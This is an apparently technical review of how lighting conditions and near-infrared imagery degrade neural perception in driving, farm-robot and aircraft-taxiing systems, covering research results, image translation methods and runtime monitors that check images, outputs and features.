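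In several case-study runs with a parked ambulance partly covering the sign, the five detectors disagreed most between about 25 and 10 metres, when the car should already have been braking. On a rainy night, their mean rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later and did not reach 0.75 until about 12.55 metres. A planner that brakes whenever the mean exceeds 0.6 would have started braking, released the brakes and started again.

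Much of the delay on the rainy night comes from the obstruction rather than the light. With the same ambulance in clear daylight, the mean was also near zero at the 25.55-metre limit, and the detectors did not reach 0.75 until the car was within 13.55 metres. The sun-glare case does not isolate the effect of light either, because the sign's colour, contrast and texture were also altered. The mean at the limit was about 0.40, roughly the same as for an altered sign under a high sun and a clear sky. The glare case also lists the sun at 10 degrees below the horizon, which seems inconsistent with direct glare. In a third run with an altered sign, dense fog and the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, the mean at the limit was only 0.02. These conditions clearly made detection worse, but fog and low light changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

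Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car at this speed, with a reaction time of one second, needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt. They used the dry-road limit as the pass mark in every scenario, so a detector could pass in a rainy run and still detect the sign too late for the car to stop.

The group also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing in front of it. At 25 miles an hour, all five scores were close to zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres, so the detectors were all wrong but agreed almost perfectly. This run tested obstruction, not light, but darkness could have the same effect on detectors that share their training images. A monitor that relies on disagreement between networks could miss such shared errors.

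### Offline error and driving on a real street

The stop-sign study scored the detectors' output, which had no effect on the simulated car's constant speed. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live camera images of a full-size Volkswagen Passat while a neural network drove it along a public street. The street had three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. The network converts each image directly into a steering command, without first producing a list of objects, so any perception error appears as a steering error.

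For the offline test, the researchers took 3,840 images from a drive in cloudy weather and altered them in about 40 ways, each at five levels of severity. They measured the squared difference between the network's commands for each altered image and its original. For the road test, they drove at 20 kilometres an hour, starting with the most severe level and moving down after each failure until the car completed the route. The table shows some of their results. The offline error is the average over the five levels, apparently in squared radians of steering-wheel angle, and the lane deviation is the average sideways distance from the normal path in the completed run.

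| Change to the image | Offline error | Highest level completed | Failure above that level | Lane deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 2 | Understeer | 0.83 m |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | 5 | None | 1.27 m |
| Darkening | 0.56 | 4 | Understeer | 0.84 m |
| Glass-like blur | 0.23 | 2 | Oversteer | 1.29 m |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 4 | Collision | 0.83 m |
| Brightening | 0.07 | 5 | None | 0.38 m |

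For the three direct changes in lighting, offline error and driving failures followed the same order. Glare caused the largest error and the most failures, darkening came next, and brightening did little harm. The other rows do not follow this pattern. Histogram equalisation, a standard way of stretching an image's contrast, produced a larger offline error than darkening, but the car completed the route at the highest level, with very jittery steering. Blur produced less than a fifth of the error of glare, but the car failed at the same three levels.

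Across all the camera tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between offline error and failure rate, and 0.50 between offline error and steering jitter, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Offline error is therefore a moderate predictor of failures on the road. The researchers also report that the five worst cases offline and the five worst on the road did not overlap. This is weak evidence against offline error as a predictor, because they seem to have driven each combination of alteration and level only once. If so, dozens of combinations share a failure rate of 100 per cent, and any choice of the worst five is arbitrary.

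The study reports no correlation between offline error and lane deviation for the camera, and the table shows little sign of a close one. The deviations are also hard to compare, because the value for glare comes from a run at level 2 and the value for darkening from one at level 4. Even without alteration, the same network deviated by 1.18 metres on average on a longer version of the route, so the 0.83-metre deviation under glare does not necessarily mean that glare made the car drive badly.

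The offline figure predicts so little partly because it is an average over frames. At 20 kilometres an hour, a constant heading error of two degrees moves a car sideways by about 19 centimetres a second, or one metre in roughly five seconds. An error that alternates between two degrees left and right has the same mean square but hardly moves the car sideways. A car that has drifted also receives images from positions that were not on the recorded drive, and the network may correct the drift or make it worse. The location of an error matters too, since many of the failures clustered in the middle of the route, where the car had to turn. A two-second error can make the car miss a bend, even though it has little effect on the average over a whole drive.

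The same effect appeared in a separate system that used a laser scanner to detect objects and plan a path around them. Simulated strong sunlight, which adds false returns to the scan, led to collisions at two of three levels. In the completed run, the system still detected 97 per cent of vehicles within five metres. Vehicles sometimes disappeared from its detections for a few frames, and the researchers suspect that even such short gaps were enough to cause a collision.

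Real glare impaired the steering network more than the table suggests. In low sun, all three runs ended in a collision, two of them within the first 14 per cent of the route. After further training with one randomly altered copy of each training image, the network completed all three runs. Three successes are weak evidence, because a network that fails 63 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of three successes in a row. The evidence is much stronger when the runs with wet ground, mud on the windscreen and raindrops are included, because the original network completed one of the 12 runs and the retrained network completed all 12. But training and testing used the same street, so the result does not show that the improvement would carry over to another one.

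### Correcting the image instead of the network

In *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) left the detector unchanged and tried to remove the change in lighting from its input. They adapted a diffusion model, the kind of generative network that produces pictures from text, to redraw each camera image as if the scene had neutral, even lighting. The detector, which they had fine-tuned only on daylight images, then searched the redrawn image for obstacles.

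The test used a simulated racetrack with about 90 traffic cones per lap. The car drove five laps in each condition, with the cones in the same places every time. The collision rate appears to be the share of cones the car hit.

| Light | Correction | Collisions per lap | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | None | 20.4 | 22.47% |
| Sunset | None | 29.8 | 32.75% |
| Sunset | Relighting | 19.4 | 21.44% |
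| Night | None | 29.6 | 32.61% |
| Night | Relighting | 22.0 | 24.55% |

At sunset, relighting brought the collision rate back to about the daytime level. At night it removed roughly four fifths of the difference between night and day, and 24.55 per cent remained. Conventional local contrast stretching had almost no effect at sunset, and at night the collision rate was slightly higher with it than with no correction. The night result for relighting is less certain than the sunset one. Collisions per lap had a standard deviation of 7.2 with relighting, so over five laps the improvement is only about twice its standard error.

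Xu and colleagues accurately describe the outcome as a recovery of near-daylight safety, but this does not show that the car was safe. It hit more than a fifth of the cones even in perfect light, so much of the remaining 24.55 per cent is unrelated to darkness. Changing the controller made nearly as much difference as relighting. With relit night images, a controller that could swerve around cones had 22.0 collisions per lap, compared with 28.8 for one that only followed the planned path. The experiment supports a claim only about the gap between dark and light in one simulator, with one type of obstacle.

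Relighting takes 62 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.7 for the detector alone, and at 20 metres a second the difference adds about 1.2 metres to the stopping distance. It can also invent details, such as different lettering on a sign, and Xu and colleagues warn that it might shift the edges of an obstacle or remove faint cues. Relighting could therefore cause a miss. On a separate set of synthetic driving images, it raised a score that penalises both misses and false detections from 0.681 to 0.855 in fog, but at sunset it lowered the score from 0.927 to 0.864 because it damaged images the detector already handled well.

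Xu and colleagues propose relighting an image only when the detector's highest confidence score falls below 0.3. When they replayed recorded sunset laps, this rule would have relit 0.4 per cent of the frames. At least one detection therefore scored 0.3 or higher in nearly every frame, yet the uncorrected car hit almost a third of the cones at sunset. One clearly visible cone is enough to keep the highest score up, even if the detector misses others. Xu and colleagues list fewer collisions with the selective rule than with continuous relighting, 23.4 per lap against 30.4, but replaying a recorded lap cannot show how the rule would have changed the car's path. The figure of 30.4 also conflicts with the 19.4 in their main results for what seems to be the same condition.

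### Separate error rates for bright and dark

Engineers can estimate the risk over more runs than anyone can drive by measuring a network's error rates on recorded images and calculating how the errors would accumulate in the closed loop. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, do this separately for each kind of light. Their main example is TaxiNet, a network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway and which way it is heading. It is part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps the aircraft on the centreline.

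The method starts with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gave each estimate for each true state. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images and 53.87 per cent of dark ones. Its errors in the dark were also biased toward one side. When the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight ahead, the network classified it as on the line but turned to that side in 621 dark images, and classified it correctly in only 499. In the bright images, the counts were 44 and 964. Errors biased this way accumulate, because the controller will repeatedly correct a deviation that is not there.

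Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities. If α(s, ŝ) is the probability of the estimate ŝ when the true state is s, the controller is π and the motion is f, the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step is

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, ŝ), summed over every ŝ for which f(s, π(ŝ)) = s′

A small example with invented numbers shows the whole calculation. A robot is either in the centre of its lane or at the edge. It drives straight on if the network reports "centre", and steers as though returning to the centre if the network reports "edge". If it steers this way when it is already in the centre, it ends up at the edge. Driving straight on from the edge takes it out of the lane, which counts as a permanent failure. The table gives the estimates for 100 images of each position in each light.

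| True position | Bright: "centre" | Bright: "edge" | Dark: "centre" | Dark: "edge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 98 | 2 | 70 | 30 |
| Edge | 5 | 95 | 40 | 60 |

Suppose the robot starts in the centre in the dark. After one step it is still there with probability 0.70 and at the edge with probability 0.30. In the second step it fails with probability 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. It is then in the centre with probability 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.67 and at the edge with probability 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The third step adds 0.21 × 0.40 = 0.084 to the failure probability, and after the fourth the total is 28 per cent. In bright light, the failure probability after four steps is 0.3 per cent. Pooling all the images and using average error rates gives 9.6 per cent, which is far too high for bright light and far too low for the dark.

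Watson and colleagues found the same pattern in a 15-state model of TaxiNet over two periods of 20 steps each. Failure meant straying more than eight metres from the line or turning more than 35 degrees away from it. If the aircraft starts on the line and straight with a probability of at least 90 per cent, the worst-case failure probability is 3.0 per cent when both periods are bright and 55.1 per cent when both are dark. Pooled images give 30.7 per cent. Bright followed by dark gives 32.3 per cent, while dark followed by bright gives 36.8 per cent, probably because a dark first period often leaves the aircraft in a poor position for the second. Starting position matters even in bright light, where the failure probability over two periods is 21.5 per cent when the aircraft most probably starts at the far right. The model heavily simplifies the real system, and Watson and colleagues advise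 against taking the absolute values too literally.

The paper also derives a bound for a vehicle that meets bright and dark periods in an unknown order. For TaxiNet and suitable starting positions, the probability of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ. This gives 52 per cent for two periods and 84 per cent for five, so the bound soon stops being useful. It holds for any order of the two conditions but does not cover a third lighting condition.

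The calculation has no matrix for dusk. Averaging the bright and dark matrices would be a guess, because low sun may cause a type of mistake that is rare in both conditions. Assigning dusk images to the dark set recreates the pooling problem on a smaller scale. Watson and colleagues name gradual changes of light as future work. They also assume that the chance of each estimate depends only on the current state and light condition. This assumption can fail even within one condition, because the same glare often affects many frames in a row. The errors are then not independent, and multiplying their probabilities can give a result that is too low or too high.

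The matrices also come from a limited number of images. In the dark example, 30 errors in 100 images are compatible with a true rate between about 21 and 40 per cent, and 40 errors with a rate between about 30 and 50 per cent. The failure probability over four steps could therefore be anywhere between 16 and 43 per cent. The probability ranges that Peper and colleagues use would allow for this uncertainty, but they still reflect the lighting in the sampled images, and error rates at dusk can fall outside them.

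## What happens when a network trained on visible images receives near-infrared ones

A near-infrared (NIR) image can be sharp, well exposed and almost free of noise, and still look unlike anything in the network's training set. It has one channel instead of three, vegetation is much brighter, and colour contrasts and fine texture change. Most edges and large shapes remain, so a person has little trouble recognising a street in NIR, but a network may have learned to rely on the cues that changed.

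Stillger and colleagues measured this loss separately from any change in the scene. They trained three segmentation networks on colour images from the video game GTA5 and tested them on RANUS, a collection of street scenes from Seoul in which aligned cameras recorded each view in both colour and NIR. They scored the networks by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, such as road or vehicle, the intersection over union is the number of pixels marked as that class in both the network's output and the label, divided by the number marked as that class in at least one of them. The mIoU is the average over all classes, given here as a percentage, so a perfect score is 100.

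| Network | mIoU, colour | mIoU, NIR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 37.85 | 21.98 | 15.87 |
| SegFormer | 40.89 | 29.50 | 11.39 |
| Mask2Former | 61.68 | 59.41 | 2.27 |

Overexposure is an unlikely explanation, because about 10 per cent of the NIR pixels were close to saturation, compared with 23 per cent of the colour pixels. The first two networks also did badly on real colour images, because game images differ from photographs. The last column is the additional loss from changing the band.

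Mask2Former lost very little. Its design may be the reason, but it is also a large network, and its makers pretrained its main part on about ten times as many photographs as were used for the other two networks. The choice of test images may also have helped. To remove badly labelled images, the researchers kept only those where the output of another Mask2Former, trained on real streets, matched more than 80 per cent of the human labelling. This could also have removed scenes that networks of this type label poorly.

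### Adapting the image to the network

A network for colour images takes three numbers per pixel, so the simplest fix is to copy the near-infrared value N into all three channels. A first-layer unit that computed w₁R + w₂G + w₃B for a pixel now computes (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)N. A unit that responds to brightness still works, because its weights have the same sign and don't cancel. A unit that subtracts red from green has weights of −1, 1 and 0, so it now outputs zero everywhere.

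For example, a leaf might have a red value of 60 and a green value of 120, while a grey road has 100 in both. The unit outputs 60 for the leaf and 0 for the road. If their NIR values are 200 and 90, copied into all three channels, the unit outputs 0 for both. Units that respond to brightness still work, but the leaf is now more than twice as bright as the road, when it used to be darker. The NIR images in RANUS already have three equal channels, so the losses in the table occur even with copying.

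Another approach is to estimate the missing colours. *Infrared Colorization Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Limmer and Lensch, 2016) does this to make NIR images easier for drivers to read on a display. An NIR image contains neither colour nor visible brightness, so the network has to estimate both, which is harder than adding colour to a black-and-white photograph whose brightness is already known. Limmer and Lensch trained their network on 32,795 aligned image pairs from sunny summer roads. It produced a coarse colour image, to which they added the fine detail of the NIR original.

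The method coloured most natural objects, such as trees and grass, convincingly. It often failed on vehicles and buildings, because a truck's shape does not determine its colour. In one scene, the green light of an LED traffic signal did not appear in the NIR image, and Limmer and Lensch concluded that no colouring method could recover it. *Toward Robust and 3D-Aware RGB-NIR Imaging in the Dark* (2026) describes the underlying ambiguity: one NIR value can correspond to several colours, which a simple network blends. It proposes learning a range of plausible colours for each NIR value.

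Work on colouring NIR images continues, for example in *Histogram Assisted Quality Aware Generative Model for Resolution Invariant NIR Image Colorization* (2026). A machine that has to act on a coloured image still gets no information about the scene that was not already in the NIR image, and the added colours are guesses based on the roads in the colouring model's training data. They might help an unchanged network by making the input look familiar, but wrong colours would make it look just as familiar.

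*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation of NIR Images* (2020) segments a substitute for each NIR image. The task was to find skin in NIR images without any NIR training data. A generative model learned to produce images resembling the red channel of visible photographs. For each NIR image, an optimisation procedure searched for the closest image the model could produce, and a network trained on red-channel images segmented the result. The search has to run again for every new image, which is a serious drawback on a moving vehicle.

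### Adapting the network to the image

The most direct remedy is fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights on NIR images in which people have labelled every pixel. It usually works well, but the labels are expensive, and annotators struggle to see the boundaries between objects in night images. *Towards All-Day Perception for Off-Road Driving* (2026) presents about 24,000 infrared images, with free space labelled pixel by pixel, as the first large infrared dataset for finding free space off-road.

 

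Labelled visible images are far more plentiful than near-infrared (NIR) ones, so many researchers convert visible images to resemble NIR. *Detection Fire in Camera RGB-NIR* (2025) first used a generative network to turn colour images of fires into NIR-like ones, which took about 48 hours. It then used greyscale conversion, after a comparison by eye suggested a similarity of 80 to 90 per cent. Greyscale is a weighted sum of red, green and blue, so it removes colour, but a dark leaf stays dark. That may matter little for a flame at night. However, the researchers also added 22,660 converted images to the test set, so their scores partly measure performance on greyscale visible images.

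### Learning the night from daytime labels

*Enabling 24-hour Agricultural Robotics* uses a more elaborate conversion, from daytime colour images to night-time NIR images. The researchers drove a robot through two strawberry farms and a carrot greenhouse, and labelled each pixel in 428 daytime and 549 night images as traversable, non-traversable or other. They used the same type of camera day and night, with a switchable infrared-cut filter and 850-nanometre lamps. Plants stand out well from soil at this wavelength, and the lamps attract fewer insects than visible-light lamps do.

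The method is unpaired, meaning it does not need day and night images of the same spot. It builds on CycleGAN, which trains two generators together. G turns a day image x into a night image, and F turns a night image into a day image. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish patches of G(x) from patches of real night images, while G learns to produce patches that the discriminator misclassifies as real. This training alone would let G produce any convincing night image, even one unrelated to x. CycleGAN therefore also penalises the difference between x and F(G(x)), which is x translated to night and back to day.

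The researchers added two components. The first accounts for the lamp's short range. Distant trees should disappear from the night image, so F could not be expected to restore them. For each column of pixels, the method finds the highest pixel that is brighter than a threshold and ignores everything above that pixel in calculating the penalty. The second component uses CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, to convert each image into a vector. Its penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors of the original and the translation, so it grows when the content changes.

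A segmentation network was then trained on the translated images and the original daytime labels, masked beyond the lamp's range. It was tested only on real night images from the strawberry farms. The table gives scores averaged over three data splits and converted to the 100-point scale.

| Source of the training images | mIoU |
|---|---|
| CycleGAN-Turbo, built on a pretrained image generator | 74.5 |
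| SSL-RGB2IR, designed for thermal images of cities | 75.4 |
| UoB, designed to transfer crop recognition between fields | 78.4 |
| The new method | 83.9 |
| Real night images with labels | 92.2 |

About one in six pixels that the network marked as traversable was something else. After the network was trained on real night images, the share was one in fourteen. Without either added component, the mIoU was 74.6. The mask alone raised it to 74.9, CLIP alone to 80.6 and both together to 83.9. The scores with CLIP alone had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across the splits, so the further 3.3 points from adding the mask could be chance.

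The study does not include a comparison with a network trained on the daytime images, either untranslated or converted to greyscale. It therefore shows that this translation method beats three others, but not how much translation itself helps. The training and test images came from the same two farms, so the scores may not carry over to other farms.

For the field run, the researchers refined the translator on all their images from the carrot greenhouse. The robot then drove 96 metres there at night, at 0.2 metres a second, without a collision. This shows that a network trained on translated images can steer a real robot in the dark, in real time, while running on the robot's own computer. One run cannot establish a low collision rate, as the earlier calculation showed. It also cannot show that the translation was necessary, because no robot drove the same rows with a differently trained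 network.

The low speed also left more room for error. The run did not include turning from one row into the next, which the researchers leave to future work.

### Training on synthetic street scenes

Synthetic images are attractive because simulation can label every pixel with almost no extra effort. But simulators almost always render visible light, so a network trained on their images and used on NIR ones must handle two changes at once, from synthetic to real and from visible to NIR. Stillger and colleagues address these changes in two steps.

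First, they adapted a diffusion model to the look of NIR using 65 real images from RANUS, which needed captions but no pixel labels. The model then redrew each game image in this style, guided by outlines of the labelled regions and estimates of depth and surface direction so that objects would stay in place.

The second step discourages the network from relying on texture. It divides an image into irregular cells and gives some of them the texture of a randomly chosen painting. If f(c) denotes the features of the image and f(s) those of the painting, the new features are

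z = σ(f(s)) · (f(c) − μ(f(c))) / σ(f(c)) + μ(f(s))

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The features take on the painting's average and spread but keep their own spatial pattern. A road may then appear to consist of brushstrokes, but its outline remains, so shape becomes the more reliable cue.

The table shows results on real NIR street scenes. The distance column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of realism, between the training images and real NIR images. Lower values mean greater similarity.

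| Training images | FID | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game images, unchanged | – | 21.57 | 28.14 | 58.95 |
| NIR style only | 105.9 | 44.95 | 41.84 | 55.26 |
| Painted texture only, whole image | 113.5 | 41.59 | 40.53 | 61.91 |
| NIR style, 8 cells, 25% painted | 113.3 | 50.44 | 42.02 | 57.16 |
| NIR style, 16 cells, 75% painted | 176.6 | 46.36 | 43.69 | 55.35 |
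| Real NIR images with labels | – | 66.99 | 62.55 | 73.48 |

The best variant raised DeepLabV3+'s score from 21.57 to 50.44. Training on real NIR images gave 66.99, so the variant closed 63.6 per cent of the gap and left 16.55 points. The best variants closed 45.2 per cent of the gap for SegFormer and 20.4 per cent for Mask2Former. In a second experiment, with 4,341 synthetic and 1,151 real images of car interiors, the best variants closed between 20.1 and 28.4 per cent of the gap and left 21 to 31 points. The researchers picked the best variant for each network by its score on labelled real images, so a developer without such images could not make that choice.

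The results also differ widely between classes, which the averages don't show. With DeepLabV3+, the score for vegetation rose from 12.5 to 72.8 and the score for road from 27.0 to 84.7. The score for people rose only from 0.2 to 1.7, and with Mask2Former it fell from 20.4 to 14.4. People make up less than 0.04 per cent of the labelled pixels in RANUS, so these two changes are uncertain, but the results don't suggest that the method makes pedestrians easier to find.

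Stillger and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to a better balance between texture and shape. They tested this with two altered versions of the real images, one with the texture smoothed away and one with patches shuffled to destroy the shapes. From the scores on the two versions, they calculated a value between 0 and 1, where higher means more reliance on shape. The results for car interiors fit their explanation, with DeepLabV3+ at 0.296 after synthetic training, 0.497 with the best variant and 0.620 after training on real images. But greater reliance on shape cannot be the whole explanation, because the order reversed on streets. There, the value was 0.371 for the network trained on real images and 0.430 for the one trained on game images, although the former segmented three times as well.

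### Realistic images with wrong labels

Translation can make a network worse. Redrawing the game images in NIR style lowered Mask2Former's score on streets from 58.95 to 55.26, contrary to the claim in the paper's discussion that all three networks improved. Mask2Former had lost only about two points to the change from visible to NIR, so the NIR style could help it only a little, and damage to the images could still lower its score.

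The diffusion model partly destroyed glasses and face masks when the guidance from the outlines was too weak. In one example from *Enabling 24-hour Agricultural Robotics*, the translator removed strawberry plants from a raised bed and added artefacts to the background. The segmentation network then classified parts of the bed as traversable and weeds on the path as crop plants.

When the translator adds or removes an object, the label stays the same and no longer matches the image. If the translator erases a plant, the network trains on bare soil labelled as an obstacle, which encourages false detections. If it adds a plant to open ground, the network trains on an obstacle labelled as free space. This is more dangerous because it encourages the network to miss obstacles.

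Measures of realism cannot detect this mismatch. The FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, not an image with its label. In the table, the training set with the worst FID gave SegFormer its best score. CycleGAN's discriminator has the same limitation, since it checks whether a patch looks like night without comparing it to the daytime original. Even the there-and-back test can miss an erased plant, because G can leave faint traces of the plant in the pixel values, from which F can restore it. Stillger and colleagues used an automatic filter to discard about a fifth of their redrawn street images, but it checked only whether the images were grey enough.

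A developer can check for damaged structure by having people relabel a sample of translated images and comparing the new labels with the inherited ones. This would not reveal wrong brightness. Two jackets that look equally black in visible light can reflect very different amounts of NIR, and the visible image doesn't show which reflects more. Only a test on real, labelled NIR images covers both problems, ideally with images from places absent from the translator's training data. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) sets up such a test for thermal cameras, where the translator must also infer which engines are warm.

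## Monitors that judge the image and the network's internal state

Even a network trained on dusk and near-infrared (NIR) images will eventually encounter light that its training data did not cover. One way to catch the resulting failures is to check each frame, or the values the network computes from it, for signs of trouble. Ferreira and colleagues classify monitors that work outside the network by whether they read its input, its internal values or its output. Such monitors do not need a rule about how objects behave over time or a second sensor for comparison.

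### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Whether an image is unfamiliar and whether the network reads it wrongly are separate questions. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is right:

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the correct answer for x. A perfect monitor would raise an alarm exactly when x is outside D. An out-of-distribution detector instead estimates whether x comes from the same distribution as the training images. A perfect such detector would raise the same alarms for two networks trained on the same images, even if only one of them works at dusk.

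The researchers demonstrate the difference with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier labelled 93.7 per cent of the original test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent when they doubled the brightness, 55.2 per cent when they tripled it and 37.9 per cent when they quadrupled it. No step clearly marks where the images become unfamiliar. If a detector raised an alarm on every image at double brightness, four in five alarms would be false.

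Suppose a detector perfectly separates the original images from an equal number brightened by a factor of 3. The classifier is wrong on 6.3 per cent of the originals and 44.8 per cent of the brightened images. The detector therefore catches 44.8 / (44.8 + 6.3), or 88 per cent, of the errors and misses those on the original images. Only 45 per cent of its alarms are for images the classifier gets wrong.

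Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector for 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network. It did best with sets showing classes the network did not know, where every answer to the unfamiliar images was wrong. Even with these sets, it typically missed more than 7 per cent of all errors. It did worse on altered images, including brightened ones. The researchers also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether they measured how well the monitors caught errors or unfamiliar images. One monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. A good published score for out-of-distribution detection is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will catch a failing network.

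*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of gap inside the operational design domain. One traffic sign may be so rare that it appears in too few training images, while another may appear often enough but the network still fails to learn it. A check for unfamiliar images may catch the rare sign but is unlikely to flag the other, because it resembles the training images.

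### Checks of brightness and operating conditions

The simplest monitors compute a few properties of the image and compare them with limits. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built one for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A network searched the camera images for people on the landing site, and the monitor computed four values between 0 and 1 for each image:

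- Brightness is the average greyscale value divided by 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255.
- Entropy measures how widely the pixel values spread. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8.
- Edge amount is the share of pixels at which a filter for sudden changes in brightness gives at least 25.

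For example, an image in which all 256 grey values are equally common has an entropy of 1. A murky image with only 16 grey values, all equally common, has an entropy of 0.5.

To set the limits, the researchers calculated each property for all training images and fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. They chose a quantile beyond which the training set had too few images to justify trusting the network. Cutting off 1 per cent at each end would exclude about 2 per cent of the training images for each property, and at most 8 per cent for all four.

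Separate limits overlook unusual combinations. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. If v is the list of property values for an image, μ is the average list in the training set and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances, the distance D is given by

D² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

If brightness and edge count have a correlation of 0.8 across the training images, a frame that is two standard deviations below average in both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the training average. A frame that is two standard deviations below average in brightness but two above in edge count has a distance of 6.3, although neither value is more extreme. A noisy night image could look like this, because noise creates small edges everywhere.

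A separate part of the monitor checked the operating conditions, with limits such as 20 to 50 metres for altitude and 10 metres a second for speed. Engineers can inspect and verify such rules easily. The 12 test flights included deliberate violations of some of these limits and produced 6,993 images, some of them blurred by adhesive tape on the lens. But all the flights took place in good daylight, so they did not test the brightness limits in poor light.

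A monitor that checks these properties easily detects a shift from visible to NIR images, but its result doesn't depend on whether the network found the pedestrian. An NIR image copied into three equal channels has a saturation of exactly zero. If the training set contained only colour images, the monitor would reject every NIR frame, even with a network such as Mask2Former, which lost only about two points on NIR street scenes. If software first added artificial colours to the image, it could pass the saturation check.

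### Operating conditions learned from simulation

Engineers often know what a machine must do but not which conditions will make it fail. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) learned these conditions from simulated runs of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline. They considered a run successful if the aircraft came within 2.5 metres of the line in 10 seconds and stayed there.

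The researchers first described a range of environments, with times from 6 am to 6 pm, six cloud types, rain in a third of cases, and various starting positions and headings. They drew 500 cases from this range and ran them in a flight simulator. From each run, they kept only information that a monitor could reliably observe during operation. They left out the camera images and the network's output because these come from the component being monitored and may themselves be wrong.

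Next, they labeled each moment of each run. A moment was "safe" if, after a gap of 5 time steps, the aircraft met the requirement in at least 8 of the next 10. The gap makes the monitor predictive, so that it raises an alarm before the aircraft has left the line. Allowing two violations in ten keeps brief, harmless deviations from counting as failures.

Finally, an algorithm learned a decision tree, a series of simple questions such as whether the time is after noon and whether the sky is clear. Because the researchers weighted the training towards false alarms, the tree raised more of them but missed fewer of the situations in which the aircraft left the runway.

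The resulting monitor raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather. At those times, the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors, and in most simulations the aircraft left the runway. The number of alarms fell sharply when heavy afternoon cloud removed the shadow. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, a 2020 study of TaxiNet, had already traced failures to the shadow, and retraining on images from those hours removed the problem.

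This is a rare example of a monitor that identifies a specific lighting problem without reading any pixels. However, it uses time of day as a proxy for the shadow's position. The rule might not carry over to a runway with a different heading or to another season, because the shadow would fall elsewhere at the same hour. The sun's direction matters even more because the camera was on the right wing.

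The tree could also learn only from its inputs, which at first did not include skid marks. With the first monitor running, the aircraft still left the runway near a long patch of black skid marks that covered the centreline. Torfah and colleagues added the presence of skid marks over the last ten time steps as an input, and the new tree learned to switch to a safe controller there. A real aircraft would need a map of the marks or some other way to detect them. The researchers illustrate the improvement with example runs but give no detection or false-alarm rates. A later paper, *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, refines such monitors with counterexamples, which are cases where the current version gives the wrong verdict.

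### Output uncertainty

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score z for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into values that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all classes j

A common uncertainty score is 1 minus the largest pₖ. With raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and background, the largest pₖ is 0.94 and the uncertainty is 0.06. If dim light reduced all three raw scores to a quarter, the largest pₖ would be 0.54 and the uncertainty 0.46. A monitor with a threshold of 0.3 would then raise an alarm.

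Softmax uses only the differences between the raw scores, so scores of 1, −2 and −3 also give 0.94, although none of the classes fits the image well. The energy score, E = −log Σ exp(zₖ), also depends on their overall level. It is −4.1 for the original scores and −1.1 for the lower ones. A higher value indicates a less familiar input.

A monitor can also run several networks on the same image, or one network several times with some units randomly switched off, and measure how much the answers vary. The standard deviation across the five stop-sign detectors was such a score, and it missed the errors they shared. Each extra run also adds computing time.

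When an object detector misses a pedestrian, it may produce no candidate for any of these scores to rate, as described earlier, and the highest score in the frame does not reveal the miss. Uncertainty scores are more useful for segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel. It therefore produces a score even where a pedestrian has disappeared into the background, although that score can still indicate high confidence in the wrong class.

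### Distance from the training data

A network's inner layers convert the image into a long list of numbers, called features, that summarise what the network has detected. A monitor can store the features of the training images and measure how far a new image's features lie from them. It can use the Mahalanobis formula, with features in place of brightness and edges, or take the average squared distance to the k nearest training examples.

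A box monitor checks features against ranges instead of measuring distance. It groups similar training examples and records the smallest and largest value of each feature in each group. These ranges define a box for the group, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new input's features lie outside every box. The check is fast because it needs only comparisons.

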